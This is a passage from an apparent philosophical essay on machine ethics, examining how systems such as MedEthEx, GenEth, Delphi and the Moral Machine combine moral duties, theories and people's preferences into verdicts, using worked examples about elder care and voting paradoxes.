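| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably because of depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

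Anderson and colleagues say that simple weights can't express how these duties relate, and the cases in the table confirm this. Let *h*, *g* and *r* be the weights for harm, good and respect for autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3*r* to be greater than 4*h* + 4*g*. The chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*g* to be greater than 2*r*, which makes 4*h* + 4*g* greater than 4*r*. So 3*r* would have to be greater than 4*r*, which is impossible unless respecting autonomy counts against an action.

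The program instead used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules. It looked for minimum differences between two actions that cover all the correct verdicts and none of those verdicts reversed. MedEthEx learned that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a serious violation of the duty to do good. The rule is sensible, and nobody had written it down beforehand.

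But the impossibility result depends on the scores the researchers chose as well as the duties, so the verdicts don't rule out weights in general. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +7 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for avoiding harm, 0.7 for doing good and 1 for autonomy would reproduce the learned rule in all 18 cases. Accepting the refusal would lead by 8 points on autonomy, and the other two duties could favor the other action by at most 7.2. In effect, the larger score gives fully autonomous refusals strict priority.

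With only four examples, much of the rule also depends on the learning method. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the rule go beyond the training cases and are "somewhat speculative". The program assumes that a verdict applies to similar cases until someone gives it a counterexample.

### From one dilemma to many

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the method to any dilemma between two actions. GenEth begins without a list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and says which action is preferable. The software then infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, the software treats this as a contradiction, and the ethicist must correct a verdict, add a feature that separates the cases or use a finer scale.

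This helps an ethicist who has overlooked something, but it also assumes that identical cases never permit different choices. If two options are incomparable, or both permissible, an ethicist could reasonably favour one on Monday and the other on Friday without any hidden feature to explain the difference, and GenEth has no way to record that.

One test concerned when a car should take control from its driver. The six training cases included a driver speeding towards a hospital, whom the car should leave alone, and a driver who hasn't braked for a person in the road. The rule GenEth learned from these cases has five conditions, any one of which makes an action preferable. One is that the action does better at keeping the car in its lane, and another is that it does better at preventing a collision.

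The rule is correct for all six cases, but those two conditions conflict when a car must leave its lane to avoid an object. One condition favors staying in the lane and the other favors leaving it, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Counting this as a tie would make the rule consistent but would defy common sense if the next lane is clear. The rule's success on the six cases is therefore little evidence that it can resolve new conflicts. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the rule, and a case like this one presumably would.

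To evaluate the learned rules, they devised an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the software's answers with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 questions about reminding patients to take medication, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the software in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, about 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without her, the ethicists agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent.

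The ethicists disagreed most about treatment refusals, the dilemma MedEthEx had dealt with eight years earlier. Medical ethics had been chosen partly because its experts agree more than those in other fields, but four outside ethicists still did not fully share the consensus.

Anderson and colleagues say that the system can learn a principle only as far as experts agree about particular cases, and that an advisor can leave the remaining decisions to its user. Anderson and Anderson go further and hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. In *GenEth*, a later version of the work, Anderson and Anderson (2018) still expect consensus in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous systems. They may be right about medication reminders, but their restriction excludes cases like the daughter's choice between the care home and the live-in carer.

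*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* objects that the Andersons' approach does not avoid moral disagreement, because there is no good reason to think that a theory of several duties is better than its rivals. It adds that machine learning may produce a hierarchy of duties that nobody can inspect, and that may contain the prejudices of ordinary people. These last two criticisms seem misplaced, because the Andersons chose logical rules so that people could read them, and took their verdicts from ethicists. The criticisms apply better to a neural network that learns from the public.

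### One verdict from a crowd

Delphi was such a network. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, released it in 2021 with the paper *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They had trained a language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements, largely from crowd workers in the United States. Visitors to its website could type in almost any action and get a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". The researchers reported that human checkers accepted up to 92.1 per cent of its judgements, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model not specially trained for the task.

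Accuracy in this sense measures agreement with people, not whether a question had a single right answer. An action would naturally be labelled "acceptable" whether 99 out of 100 people call it acceptable or only 51 do. A model that learns such labels can predict the majority view well without indicating when the majority was narrow. Users also found that small changes in wording could reverse a verdict, and that adding a phrase about making everyone happy could get atrocities approved.

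Zeerak Talat and colleagues (2022) criticised the whole project of learning ethical judgments from text in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argued, among other things, that the approach conflates description with prescription, because the training data record what some people thought, while the output reads as a statement of what one ought to do.

The researchers later conceded much of this. In a 2025 article for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States. They report that it has limited cultural awareness and is prone to bias, and suggest using it as one component among several. The claim that Delphi predicts these judgements is more modest and easier to defend than what the website's one-line verdicts implied, because such a prediction can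 be accurate even if the action has no single correct assessment.

### The same factors, different results

Weighted sums, learned rules and Delphi all turn the description of a case into a verdict, but they hide different choices. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) divides the process into three stages. In moral evaluation, the machine identifies the morally relevant factors and works out how well each option does on them. In moral assessment, it determines which options are permissible. In moral decision, it selects one or more of the permissible options and acts.

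Baum and Slavkovik use the example of the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked, badly frightened child during the Vietnam War. A social media company's software has to censor a post containing the picture or leave it up. They rate both options on three factors as favourable (+), neutral (0) or unfavourable (−).

| Option | Naked child | Public domain | Historical importance |
|---|---|---|---|
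| Censor the post | + | 0 | − |
| Leave it up | − | + | + |

Whether the marks single out one option can depend on how they are combined. Counting the favourable marks gives censoring 1 and leaving the post up 2, so leaving it up wins. Another method gives each option the mark on its most decisive factor. If that factor is historical importance for censoring and the child's nakedness for leaving the post up, both options get a minus and they tie.

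The options tie because a different factor is decisive for each. The software would censor the picture if the child's nakedness were decisive for both, and would leave it up if historical importance were. A designer who says only that "the most important factor decides" has therefore not settled whether the result is censorship, leaving the picture up, or a tie.

Even if everyone agrees about the photograph, which options are permissible also depends on the rule for permissibility. If an option needs at least two favourable marks, only leaving the post up is permissible. If it needs only one, both options are. If any unfavourable mark vetoes an option, neither is.

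Baum and Slavkovik also propose conditions that any method for combining moral values into an overall value should meet, which they regard as minimal and widely accepted. One is that adding a favourable value must always raise the total. A plain sum meets this condition, but the rule that uses only the decisive factor does not, because adding a minor benefit leaves that factor's mark unchanged. An average also fails, because it falls when the added value is favourable but below the existing average. Anyone who thinks that only the most decisive factor counts, or who agrees with Chang that a good addition can spoil the balance of a whole, should reject the condition.

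A single weighted sum omits a separate check on which options are permissible. Suppose the daughter uses weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which give the care home (A) the highest total. If the advisor's experts have ruled out moving a competent adult against his will, the assessment stage removes A before the decision stage compares totals, and C wins with 6.25 against 5.75 for B. Baum and Slavkovik also allow for cases where no option is permissible, in which the machine might choose the least objectionable option, ask a person or wait. They don't require the evaluation to produce one number, since a partial ranking may be enough to establish what is permissible.

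### Do everyday choices reveal the weights?

A monist can reply that the weights are less mysterious than this makes them seem. People trade safety against freedom and money every day when they drive to the shops, let their children climb trees or buy the cheaper smoke alarm. If they can make these choices, they must already give each value some weight, and software could infer those weights from their choices.

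Suppose the daughter pays £40 a year for equipment that prevents one fall, but refuses to pay £4,000 a year for a night carer who would prevent one more. If she cares equally about both falls, preventing one is worth between £40 and £4,000 to her. Her choices are evidence of what she values, but they leave a hundredfold range. Similarly, if she eventually chooses the live-in carer as the best of the four care options, and a weighted sum describes her values, her weight for safety could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.75.

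More choices would narrow the range, provided that some set of weights fits them all. No weights fit the four MedEthEx verdicts with the scores that the researchers used, and none fit the preferences of someone who ranks (4, 4) above both (10, 0) and (0, 10). The monist can adjust the scores until some weights fit, as with the score of +7 for autonomous refusals. But if software may adjust both scores and weights, many combinations will match the same choices, and they can give different advice about the next one.

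A person's choice is also ambiguous evidence of what they thought. If the daughter chooses the care home, she may have judged it better than the live-in carer, or she may have found neither better and had to choose anyway. Software could ask whether a ten-pound discount on the carer would have changed her mind, but if it wouldn't, she may either strongly prefer the care home or regard the two as incomparable. The software has to ask her which is true, because her choice is consistent with both.

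If her choices were complete, consistent and regular enough to determine her weights exactly, they would show that she trades safety for autonomy at a definite rate, but not that both are forms of one basic value. Similarly, the exchange rate between pounds and dollars doesn't show that both are amounts of a third currency. A pluralist such as Griffin, who thinks that distinct values are comparable, could accept all of these weights. The monist's reply therefore supports the assumption that there is a best action more than it supports monism.

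Inferring weights from people's choices also fits poorly with the reasons for building an advisor. Giubilini and Savulescu want one because people's everyday choices fall short of their own standards, through haste, ignorance and bias. Weights inferred from those choices would reproduce the same shortcomings. Someone who buys eggs from caged hens because she is in a hurry would get an advisor that gives little weight to hens' welfare.

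The monist could infer weights only from choices that people made carefully and still endorse. This is more promising, and close to what the Andersons did when they selected cases with agreed answers. But a person's confident judgements will mostly concern cases where one option is clearly better, and many different weights give the same answer in those cases. Finding weights that separate A from C would require confident judgements about similarly close cases, which she doesn't have.

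## Can many moral views be combined into one verdict?

A daughter who can't say how much her father's safety should count may be facing moral uncertainty, meaning she believes that some moral theory gives the right answer but doesn't know which theory is true. She may instead be facing disagreement, where she is sure of her own view but shares the decision with relatives who hold other views. Or she may be a pluralist, who thinks that safety, autonomy and fairness all really matter.

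Moral uncertainty, disagreement and pluralism are easy to confuse because the same formula, a weighted sum of scores, seems to fit each of them. The weights mean different things in each case. Under uncertainty, they are credences, or degrees of belief, so a weight of 0.3 means that a theory is 30 per cent likely to be true. Under disagreement, they are the shares of people who support each theory, and 30 per cent support doesn't make a theory 30 per cent likely to be true. Under pluralism, they measure how important each value is, and someone can be certain that a value matters a little.

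New information would also affect these situations differently. If rival theories are incompatible, at most one is true, and a person who learned which one could ignore the rest. If several values are real, complete knowledge would leave them all in place, and choosing one option would still mean losing something that mattered. People, unlike theories or values, can complain that a procedure treated them unfairly.

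### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) presents the best-known method for handling moral uncertainty. An option's choiceworthiness according to a moral theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by the person's credence in each. When these averages exist, an option is appropriate if no other option has a higher one. "Appropriate" means what a rational and morally conscientious person with those credences would choose, which may differ from what the true theory recommends.

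Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in theory 1 and 0.4 in theory 2, and can choose X or Y.

| | Credence | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 6 | 4 |

X wins by 6 to 4. A simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, would also pick X, because it follows whichever theory the person finds most likely. But My Favourite Theory and maximising expected choiceworthiness can disagree when a compromise is available. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is evenly divided over whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. She has three options: one is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, another is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. My Favourite Theory never selects the third option, although it is the only one that avoids a serious risk of grave wrongdoing. Maximising expected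 choiceworthiness does select it, so this rule can recommend an action that is not best on any theory the person takes seriously.

They also argue that moral uncertainty should work like uncertainty about facts. Suppose Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is one. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might need to find the source of her doubt before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. It also doesn't matter that moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. The same is true of the thousandth digit of π, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still value a bet that pays one dollar if the digit is 7 at about ten cents.

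A common objection is that the method demands too much. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give away a large part of their income. Even someone who rejects his argument should give it some credence, and everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, so giving looks like the safe choice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the demandingness of Singer's view is already a reason to give it less credence, so using it again to reject the method would count it twice. They add that a typical person should have some credence in the view that spending the money on herself and her family is best, all things considered, in which case giving carries a moral risk too.

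### The problem of scale

If we double theory 2's scores, so that it gives X 0 and Y 20, the expected choiceworthiness of Y rises from 4 to 8 and Y wins. Any multiplier above 1.5 would also make Y win. But multiplying the scores doesn't change the content of theory 2, which is that Y is better than X. Many theories have at most an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, on which both the unit and the zero are arbitrary. Changing the unit can reverse the verdict, as doubling does here, but changing the zero has no effect here, because adding 100 to both of theory 2's scores raises both totals by 40.

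Two moral theories sometimes share a unit of value. If they disagree only about whether animals count, their agreement about human beings provides one. It is harder to say how many lies, on a duty-based theory, are as bad as a given loss of happiness on a utilitarian one. Even when theories share a unit, a very unlikely theory can outweigh the others if its stakes are high enough, which philosophers call fanaticism. For example, a theory with a credence of 0.01 and 1,000 points at stake outweighs one with a credence of 0.99 and 10 points at stake, by 10 to 9.9.

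A designer can instead force theories onto a common scale. The simplest method gives each theory's best available option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. X then gets 0.6 and Y gets 0.4, however large theory 2's original numbers were. A more elaborate method rescales the theories so that their scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. MacAskill and colleagues favour the second method when theories share no unit.

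The two methods can disagree. Suppose theory 1 gives a score of 10 to the first of four options, theory 2 gives 10 to the second and third, and all other scores are 0. With credences of 0.48 in theory 1 and 0.52 in theory 2, the best-and-worst method favours theory 2's options, by 0.52 to 0.48. Equal variance favours theory 1's option, by about 1.11 to 1.04, because theory 1's scores, which single out one option, vary less before rescaling and so are multiplied by a larger factor. Both methods also discard information about how much is at stake, so a theory on which the choice is trivial gets the same range, or the same variance, as one on which it is a matter of life and death.

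Rescaling doesn't help with a theory on which some values are incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues point out that no choiceworthiness function can represent such a theory, because giving each option a single number makes all the options comparable. So if the daughter regards the care home (A) and the live-in carer (C) as incomparable, her view can't go into the formula as it stands. A designer who assigns numbers to the options anyway replaces her pluralism with a theory on which they are comparable.

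### Voting and bargaining among theories

The Borda count can combine even theories that only rank options. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, and the software multiplies those points by the credence in that theory. This method needs no common unit of value, but it treats every step in a ranking as equally large.

The moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009, replaces the formula with negotiation. Each theory is represented in an imaginary parliament by delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain before they vote. They bargain as if an option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, though the option with the most votes wins. Believing this gives delegates of the larger groups a reason to bargain with the smaller ones.

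Suppose theory 1 has 60 delegates out of 100 and theory 2 has 40, and they disagree on two issues. On its own scale, theory 1 gains 10 from winning the first issue and 2 from winning the second. On theory 2's scale, the gains are 2 and 10. If the delegates expect a 60–40 lottery on each issue, theory 1's expected total gain is 7.2 and theory 2's is 4.8. If each theory gives way on the issue it cares less about, both gain 10. Delegates only need to compare gains within their own theory, so the deal doesn't require a common scale. But a programmer would have to choose the bargaining rules, and different rules may produce different agreements.

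The Nash product multiplies scores instead of adding them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) notes that it shares many virtues with Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's version of the moral parliament, though they don't argue for the product. To combine moral theories, we can first raise each theory's score to the power of our credence in that theory. Suppose three options score (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5) on two theories with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. The products are about 4.0, 2.5 and 5.0, so the third option, a compromise, wins. Expected choiceworthiness, which adds the scores weighted by credence, would reject it whatever the credences were.

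Doubling theory 2's scores no longer affects the result, because it multiplies all three products by the same amount. But the result now depends on where zero falls on each theory's scale. If we add 100 to each of theory 1's scores, the products become about 17, 40 and 31, and the option that scores lowest on theory 1 wins. The Nash product was designed for bargaining, where zero can stand for what each party gets if talks fail, but it is unclear what zero would stand for in a moral theory.

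### Whether to steal the insulin

A planning method from 2025 needs neither the unit nor the zero, because it uses only which outcomes and plans are better according to each theory. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an old case. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it.

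In the simple version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving is 16 per cent. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both he and Carla live, a 15 per cent chance that only he dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies and a 10 per cent chance that both die. One theory is utilitarian and counts each death as −10, so the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. The other theory forbids stealing absolutely.

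The method builds on hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of judging a decision by imagining how it would look from each of its possible outcomes. The method has three steps.

1. Each possible outcome of a plan supplies an argument that the plan was right.
2. An outcome of a rival plan attacks that argument if some theory prefers the rival outcome and could also have expected the rival plan to do better.
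3. The software adds up the probabilities of each plan's attacked outcomes and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

The utilitarian theory attacks waiting in every outcome where Hal dies, for a total of 0.84. The ban attacks stealing in every outcome, because Hal has stolen even if everyone lives, for a total of 1. Waiting has the lower total, so the software recommends it, although it gives Hal a 16 per cent chance of survival and stealing would give him 75 per cent.

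The ban wins because its attack is certain, whereas the harms that the utilitarian points to are only probable, and the method does not compare the seriousness of a theft with that of a death. The method therefore favors a theory under which a violation is always certain over one based on the risk of harm.

A fuller experiment covers 200 minutes in ten-minute steps. Hal can now be caught, and he can leave money for Carla. The experiment also treats Hal's welfare and Carla's as separate theories. When these rank equally, the software chooses stealing, with a total of 0.109. Adding the ban at the same rank raises the total to 0.237, but the software still chooses stealing. If Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal has to wait, because nothing may put her at risk.

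The same ban prevailed in the simple model but not in the fuller one. Kolker and colleagues let the people who approve the system, such as its owners, regulators or those it affects, choose and rank the theories. These decisions, and the way the programmer models the case, have much of the influence on the verdict that weights had in a weighted sum.

### Credences that depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, keep expected choiceworthiness but argue that credences should change with circumstances. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade. Two rooms are on fire, and the robot can deal with only one. One room contains scarce insulin that could save many lives if the blockade lasts, and the other contains an unconscious patient. The robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is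 unreliable, but it needs no forecast to follow a rule about saving people in immediate danger.

The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory of duties. Because the forecast for the room on the left is poor, the robot multiplies the utilitarian credence for that room by 0.1, which gives 0.06 and 0.4. It then rescales these to add up to 1, which gives about 0.13 and 0.87. The credences for the room on the right stay at 0.6 and 0.4, so each option now has its own set of credences.

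This means the method can choose an option that every theory ranks below another. Suppose act utilitarianism scores left 1 and right 0, while a second theory, which mixes rules with utilitarian calculation, scores left 4 and right 3. In this version, the robot's limits leave the credences in the two theories at 0.6 and 0.4 for left but shift them to 0.13 and 0.87 for right, because only the second theory's rule about saving lives remains reliable. The weighted total is 2.2 for left and 2.61 for right, so the robot goes right even though both theories rank left higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall verdict does too.

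Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a fault and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. In Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, women had a lower admission rate than men overall, largely because more of them applied to departments that admitted few applicants. Yet women had the higher rate in four of the six largest departments.

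The reversal is hard to trust because it depends on an arbitrary zero. Adding one point to both of act utilitarianism's scores doesn't change how the theory compares the options. But with a different set of credences for each option, it raises left's total by 0.6 and right's by only 0.13, so left wins by 2.8 to 2.74. A simpler way to handle an unreliable forecast is to include the uncertainty about the blockade in each theory's scores. The credences could then stay the same for both rooms, and the robot would never reject an option that every theory favours.

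Szabo and Modgil also let credences represent the share of people who favour each theory. A slow processor gives the robot good reason to distrust its own forecast, but not to count fewer of the utilitarians.

### A family that votes in a circle

Suppose the daughter is no longer unsure, but has to decide with her father and brother. All three accept the scores in the care table and differ only in how much weight they give to safety, autonomy and fairness.

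| | Weights | A: care home | B: no change | C: live-in carer | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 3.70 | 8.20 | 6.90 | B, C, A |
| Daughter | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | 6.25 | 5.85 | 6.75 | C, A, B |
| Brother | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 7.50 | 5.60 | 5.50 | A, B, C |

The daughter and the brother prefer A to B, the father and the brother prefer B to C, and the father and the daughter prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the family has no majority favourite, even though each member ranks all three options and has a clear first choice. A group can therefore lack a best option even if monists are right about each person in it.

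Holding the votes in sequence produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order. If the family votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, it ends up with C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not a quirk of majority voting. His theorem is about rules that turn a finite number of people's rankings of at least three options into one group ranking. He set out conditions that such a rule might reasonably meet:

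- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group. (This is the weak Pareto principle again.)
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No one person is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

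Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting fails because its rankings are not always transitive. The Borda count fails independence, as the family example shows. With only A, B and C to rank, each option gets 3 points and they tie. Suppose the family adds occasional visits (D), which come second under the father's weights, between B and C, and last under the others'. The totals are now 5 for A, 6 for B, 5 for C and 2 for D. B wins, although nobody has changed how they rank A, B and C, and D is nobody's first choice.

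The theorem also applies to a set of values, if each value only ranks the options and the software cannot compare the gaps between them. But its conditions may be less compelling for values than for people. The condition that rules out a dictator makes sense for a group of people because a dictator is unfair to the others. A "dictator" among values is just a value with strict priority, and someone who puts avoiding murder before everything else isn't treating the other values unfairly. A voting rule that is good for a family may therefore be a poor model of one person's conscience.

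### An impossibility result without voters

Peter Eckersley applied a different set of theorems to AI in a 2019 paper, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. These theorems concern conflicts between principles rather than between voters. They come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The best-known case comes from Derek Parfit's work.

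Suppose 1,000 people have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100. Adding a million people whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1, doesn't seem to make things worse if the first group is unaffected. A population of the same size as this mixed one, but with everyone at level 2, has higher total and average welfare, so it seems better. A complete and transitive ranking that respects both judgements must put 1,001,000 people with lives barely worth living above 1,000 people with excellent ones. Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant.

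A utility function gives every outcome a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive. Eckersley concluded that a machine with a single utility function would have to violate some strong moral intuition, and that machines making high-stakes decisions should not have such a function. He suggested objectives that leave some outcomes unranked, or whose rankings are uncertain.

A total utilitarian can write down such a utility function by accepting the repugnant conclusion, so the theorems don't show that it is impossible. Leaving outcomes unranked lets a machine avoid ranking the huge population above the small one. But the machine still can't rank the small one higher without contradicting one of the two judgements, because the small population would then also be better than the mixed one. Still, anyone who finds all the principles convincing has a reason to expect gaps in the ranking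 that don't come from disagreement between people.

### Polling the public about crashes

The largest attempt to collect moral preferences for machines is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018. It showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and asked them to choose between two outcomes, such as killing three passengers or two pedestrians. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. They generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied between regions.

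In the same year, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the answers of 1.3 million visitors to build a voting system. They estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to features of a crash, such as the number of children involved. They then averaged the weights into a single model of the whole group. For a new crash, the system picks the outcome that scores highest under the averaged weights. The researchers proved that, if preferences fit their statistical model, standard voting rules such as the Borda count would choose the same outcome.

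This system can't produce a cycle, because every outcome gets a number. Applied to the family, it would average the three sets of weights and choose B, with 6.55 against 6.38 for C and 5.82 for A. The result wouldn't show that two of the three prefer A to B. The system also avoids Arrow's theorem only by using more than rankings, so the problem of scale arises again. If we double all of the daughter's totals before averaging, C wins instead. Giving everyone weights that add up to 1 is therefore a decision about how much each person's view counts.

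The survey's format also matters, because people who can't answer "neither" have to state a preference even if they have none. In a 2020 reply in *Nature*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued that these forced choices made people look keener on unequal treatment than they are. When they let people ask for equal treatment, participants overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status.

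Moore and colleagues studied which way of combining scores people consider fair. They asked adults in the United States to choose the best compromise among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal saves two groups 101 dollars per medical visit and the third group one dollar, while another saves all three groups 51 dollars. Adding the savings favours the unequal proposal, by 203 to 153, while multiplying them (the Nash product) favours the equal one, by 132,651 to 10,201.

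When the product and sum rules disagreed and participants saw only numbers, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. When participants also saw charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 matched the product. In control scenarios, where both rules recommended the same proposal, participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 responses, so many of them probably found the bare numbers confusing. The results support multiplying over adding for compromises between groups, at least among Americans. They don't show that someone unsure which moral theory is true should do the same, because a theory, unlike a group of people, isn't harmed when the option it recommends is rejected.

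How often the choice of rule matters seems to depend on the dilemmas. Moore and colleagues estimate that adding and multiplying disagree in 0.7 per cent of cases based on the Moral Machine and in 15 per cent of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday dilemmas and the values relevant to them.

### Who chooses the voting rule?

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should use social choice theory, the study of rules for collective decisions, to deal with conflicting human feedback. Companies already train language models on the judgements of many people who disagree, and the training combines those judgements even if nobody has considered how. The researchers argue that it would be better to choose the method deliberately, based on its known properties. One property they stress is independence of clones, which means adding near-copies of an option shouldn't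 change the result. Another is strategy-proofness, which means nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Baum and Slavkovik reply that social aggregation "merely relocates" the moral questions. Someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to measure what they think and which rule to use. Even anonymity, the condition that it shouldn't matter who casts which vote, is open to moral objection. A person's experience may give their judgement special standing, and some matters may not be for the group to decide. If someone considers nudity wrong and wants their phone to block it, a poll of other users would be irrelevant. Amartya Sen tried to capture this idea with a condition that gives individuals the final say on certain issues, and proved that it can conflict with the Pareto principle.

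The two positions are closer than they seem. Conitzer and colleagues also ask who should give feedback and in what form, and Baum and Slavkovik would keep aggregation but want designers to state its assumptions and leave them open to challenge. Moving a moral choice into a voting rule can be an improvement if people can see the rule and object to it, which is harder when the choice is built into averaged weights or a trained model. But social choice theory alone can't supply the rule, because it shows which conditions conflict but not which one the family should give up.

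In the family's case, the outcome depends on who has standing to veto an option. If the father may veto being moved out of his home, A is eliminated and B beats C by two votes to one. If the brother may veto an arrangement he would have to help pay for and can barely afford, C is eliminated and A beats B by two votes to one.

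## Do people have one stable moral framework for an advisor to follow?

A family vote treats the daughter as one voter with one set of weights, but her weights may change from one day to the next. Suppose that on Monday, after her father has had a fall, she goes through the family's debts, and that on Friday he tells her what his garden means to him. (A is the care home, B is no change and C is the live-in carer.)

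| | Safety, autonomy, fairness | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 7.30 | 6.10 | 5.10 | A |
| Friday | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 4.35 | 7.15 | 7.45 | C |
| Average of the two | 0.35, 0.375, 0.275 | 5.83 | 6.63 | 6.28 | B |

The advisor would recommend the care home with Monday's weights and the live-in carer with Friday's. If it averaged the two sets, it would recommend leaving things as they are, which came second on both days. Whether that is a sensible compromise or advice based on a view she has never held depends on why her weights changed.

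### The argument from psychology

Liu and colleagues think that shifts like this are a normal part of moral thinking and that users therefore have no single framework to give an advisor. Their argument has four steps.

1. People hold several moral values, which compete with one another.
2. Which value governs a judgement depends on the context, the wording and the time.
3. Judgements draw on two learning systems, whose influence also varies.
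4. So there is no moment at which a user is free of these influences and can enter her "true" values.

To support the second step, Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which people's judgements depended on whether someone did harm by acting or by failing to act, whether they intended it, and whether they touched the victim. This evidence is mixed, because intention matters in many moral theories, so a person who responds to it isn't changing frameworks. Pure framing effects, where only the wording changes, are better evidence, but most experiments give each wording to a different group. If 60 per cent of one group approve of an action and 40 per cent of the other do, then anything from a fifth of people to all of them might have answered differently under the other wording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between groups can't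 show by themselves how large these effects are.

Other people's opinions may also influence people's moral judgements. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), an experiment with 2,159 adults and a pool of 135 dilemmas, links people's judgements to how controversial a dilemma is and how certain a group is about it.

Of the two learning systems in the third step, the model-free system attaches value to an action itself, based on how similar actions turned out before, while the model-based system predicts the action's outcome and values that. The daughter may feel that putting a parent in a home is a betrayal because the people around her have always reacted to it that way. She may also expect that her father would be safer there. Experience, incentives, goals and the complexity of the task all affect which system has more influence, so she could reach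 different conclusions from the same facts.

Liu and colleagues conclude that people construct their preferences when they need them. The daughter could update her settings whenever she noticed that her preferences had changed, but she might notice only after acting on outdated advice.

The first three steps don't fully support the conclusion. Outside influences affect every thermometer reading too, but the average of several readings is a good estimate of the temperature. Asking the daughter several times would work the same way if passing influences shift her answers around a settled view. It would fail if she had no settled view, but having two learning systems doesn't show that she lacks one, because a person can have firm values and still sometimes act from habit.

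### Is the inconsistency useful?

According to Liu and colleagues, some apparent inconsistencies in moral judgment serve a purpose. When people blame someone, they consider whether that person caused the harm, whether it was deliberate and how bad it was. When they praise someone, they care more about the motive. Liu and colleagues think this is because blame mainly serves to punish, while praise builds relationships. Yet people generally believe that praise and blame work alike, or should. A user might therefore ask the advisor to help her apply one standard to both, and get advice that conflicts with their different purposes.

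A person who uses one rule for praise and another for blame could still have a stable moral framework, because the framework could contain both rules. The difference is a problem, though, for a user who misunderstands her own psychology.

Liu and colleagues also call flexibility vital more generally, because people have to respond to new and complicated social situations. This is plausible for some changes. If the daughter gives more weight to safety after her father falls, she may have learned how much harm a fall can do him. But they also mention that people pay less attention to causes and intentions when they blame members of another group, and few people who noticed this habit in themselves would want to keep it. So any claim that a particular change is useful needs a separate argument.

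### The same dilemma a week later

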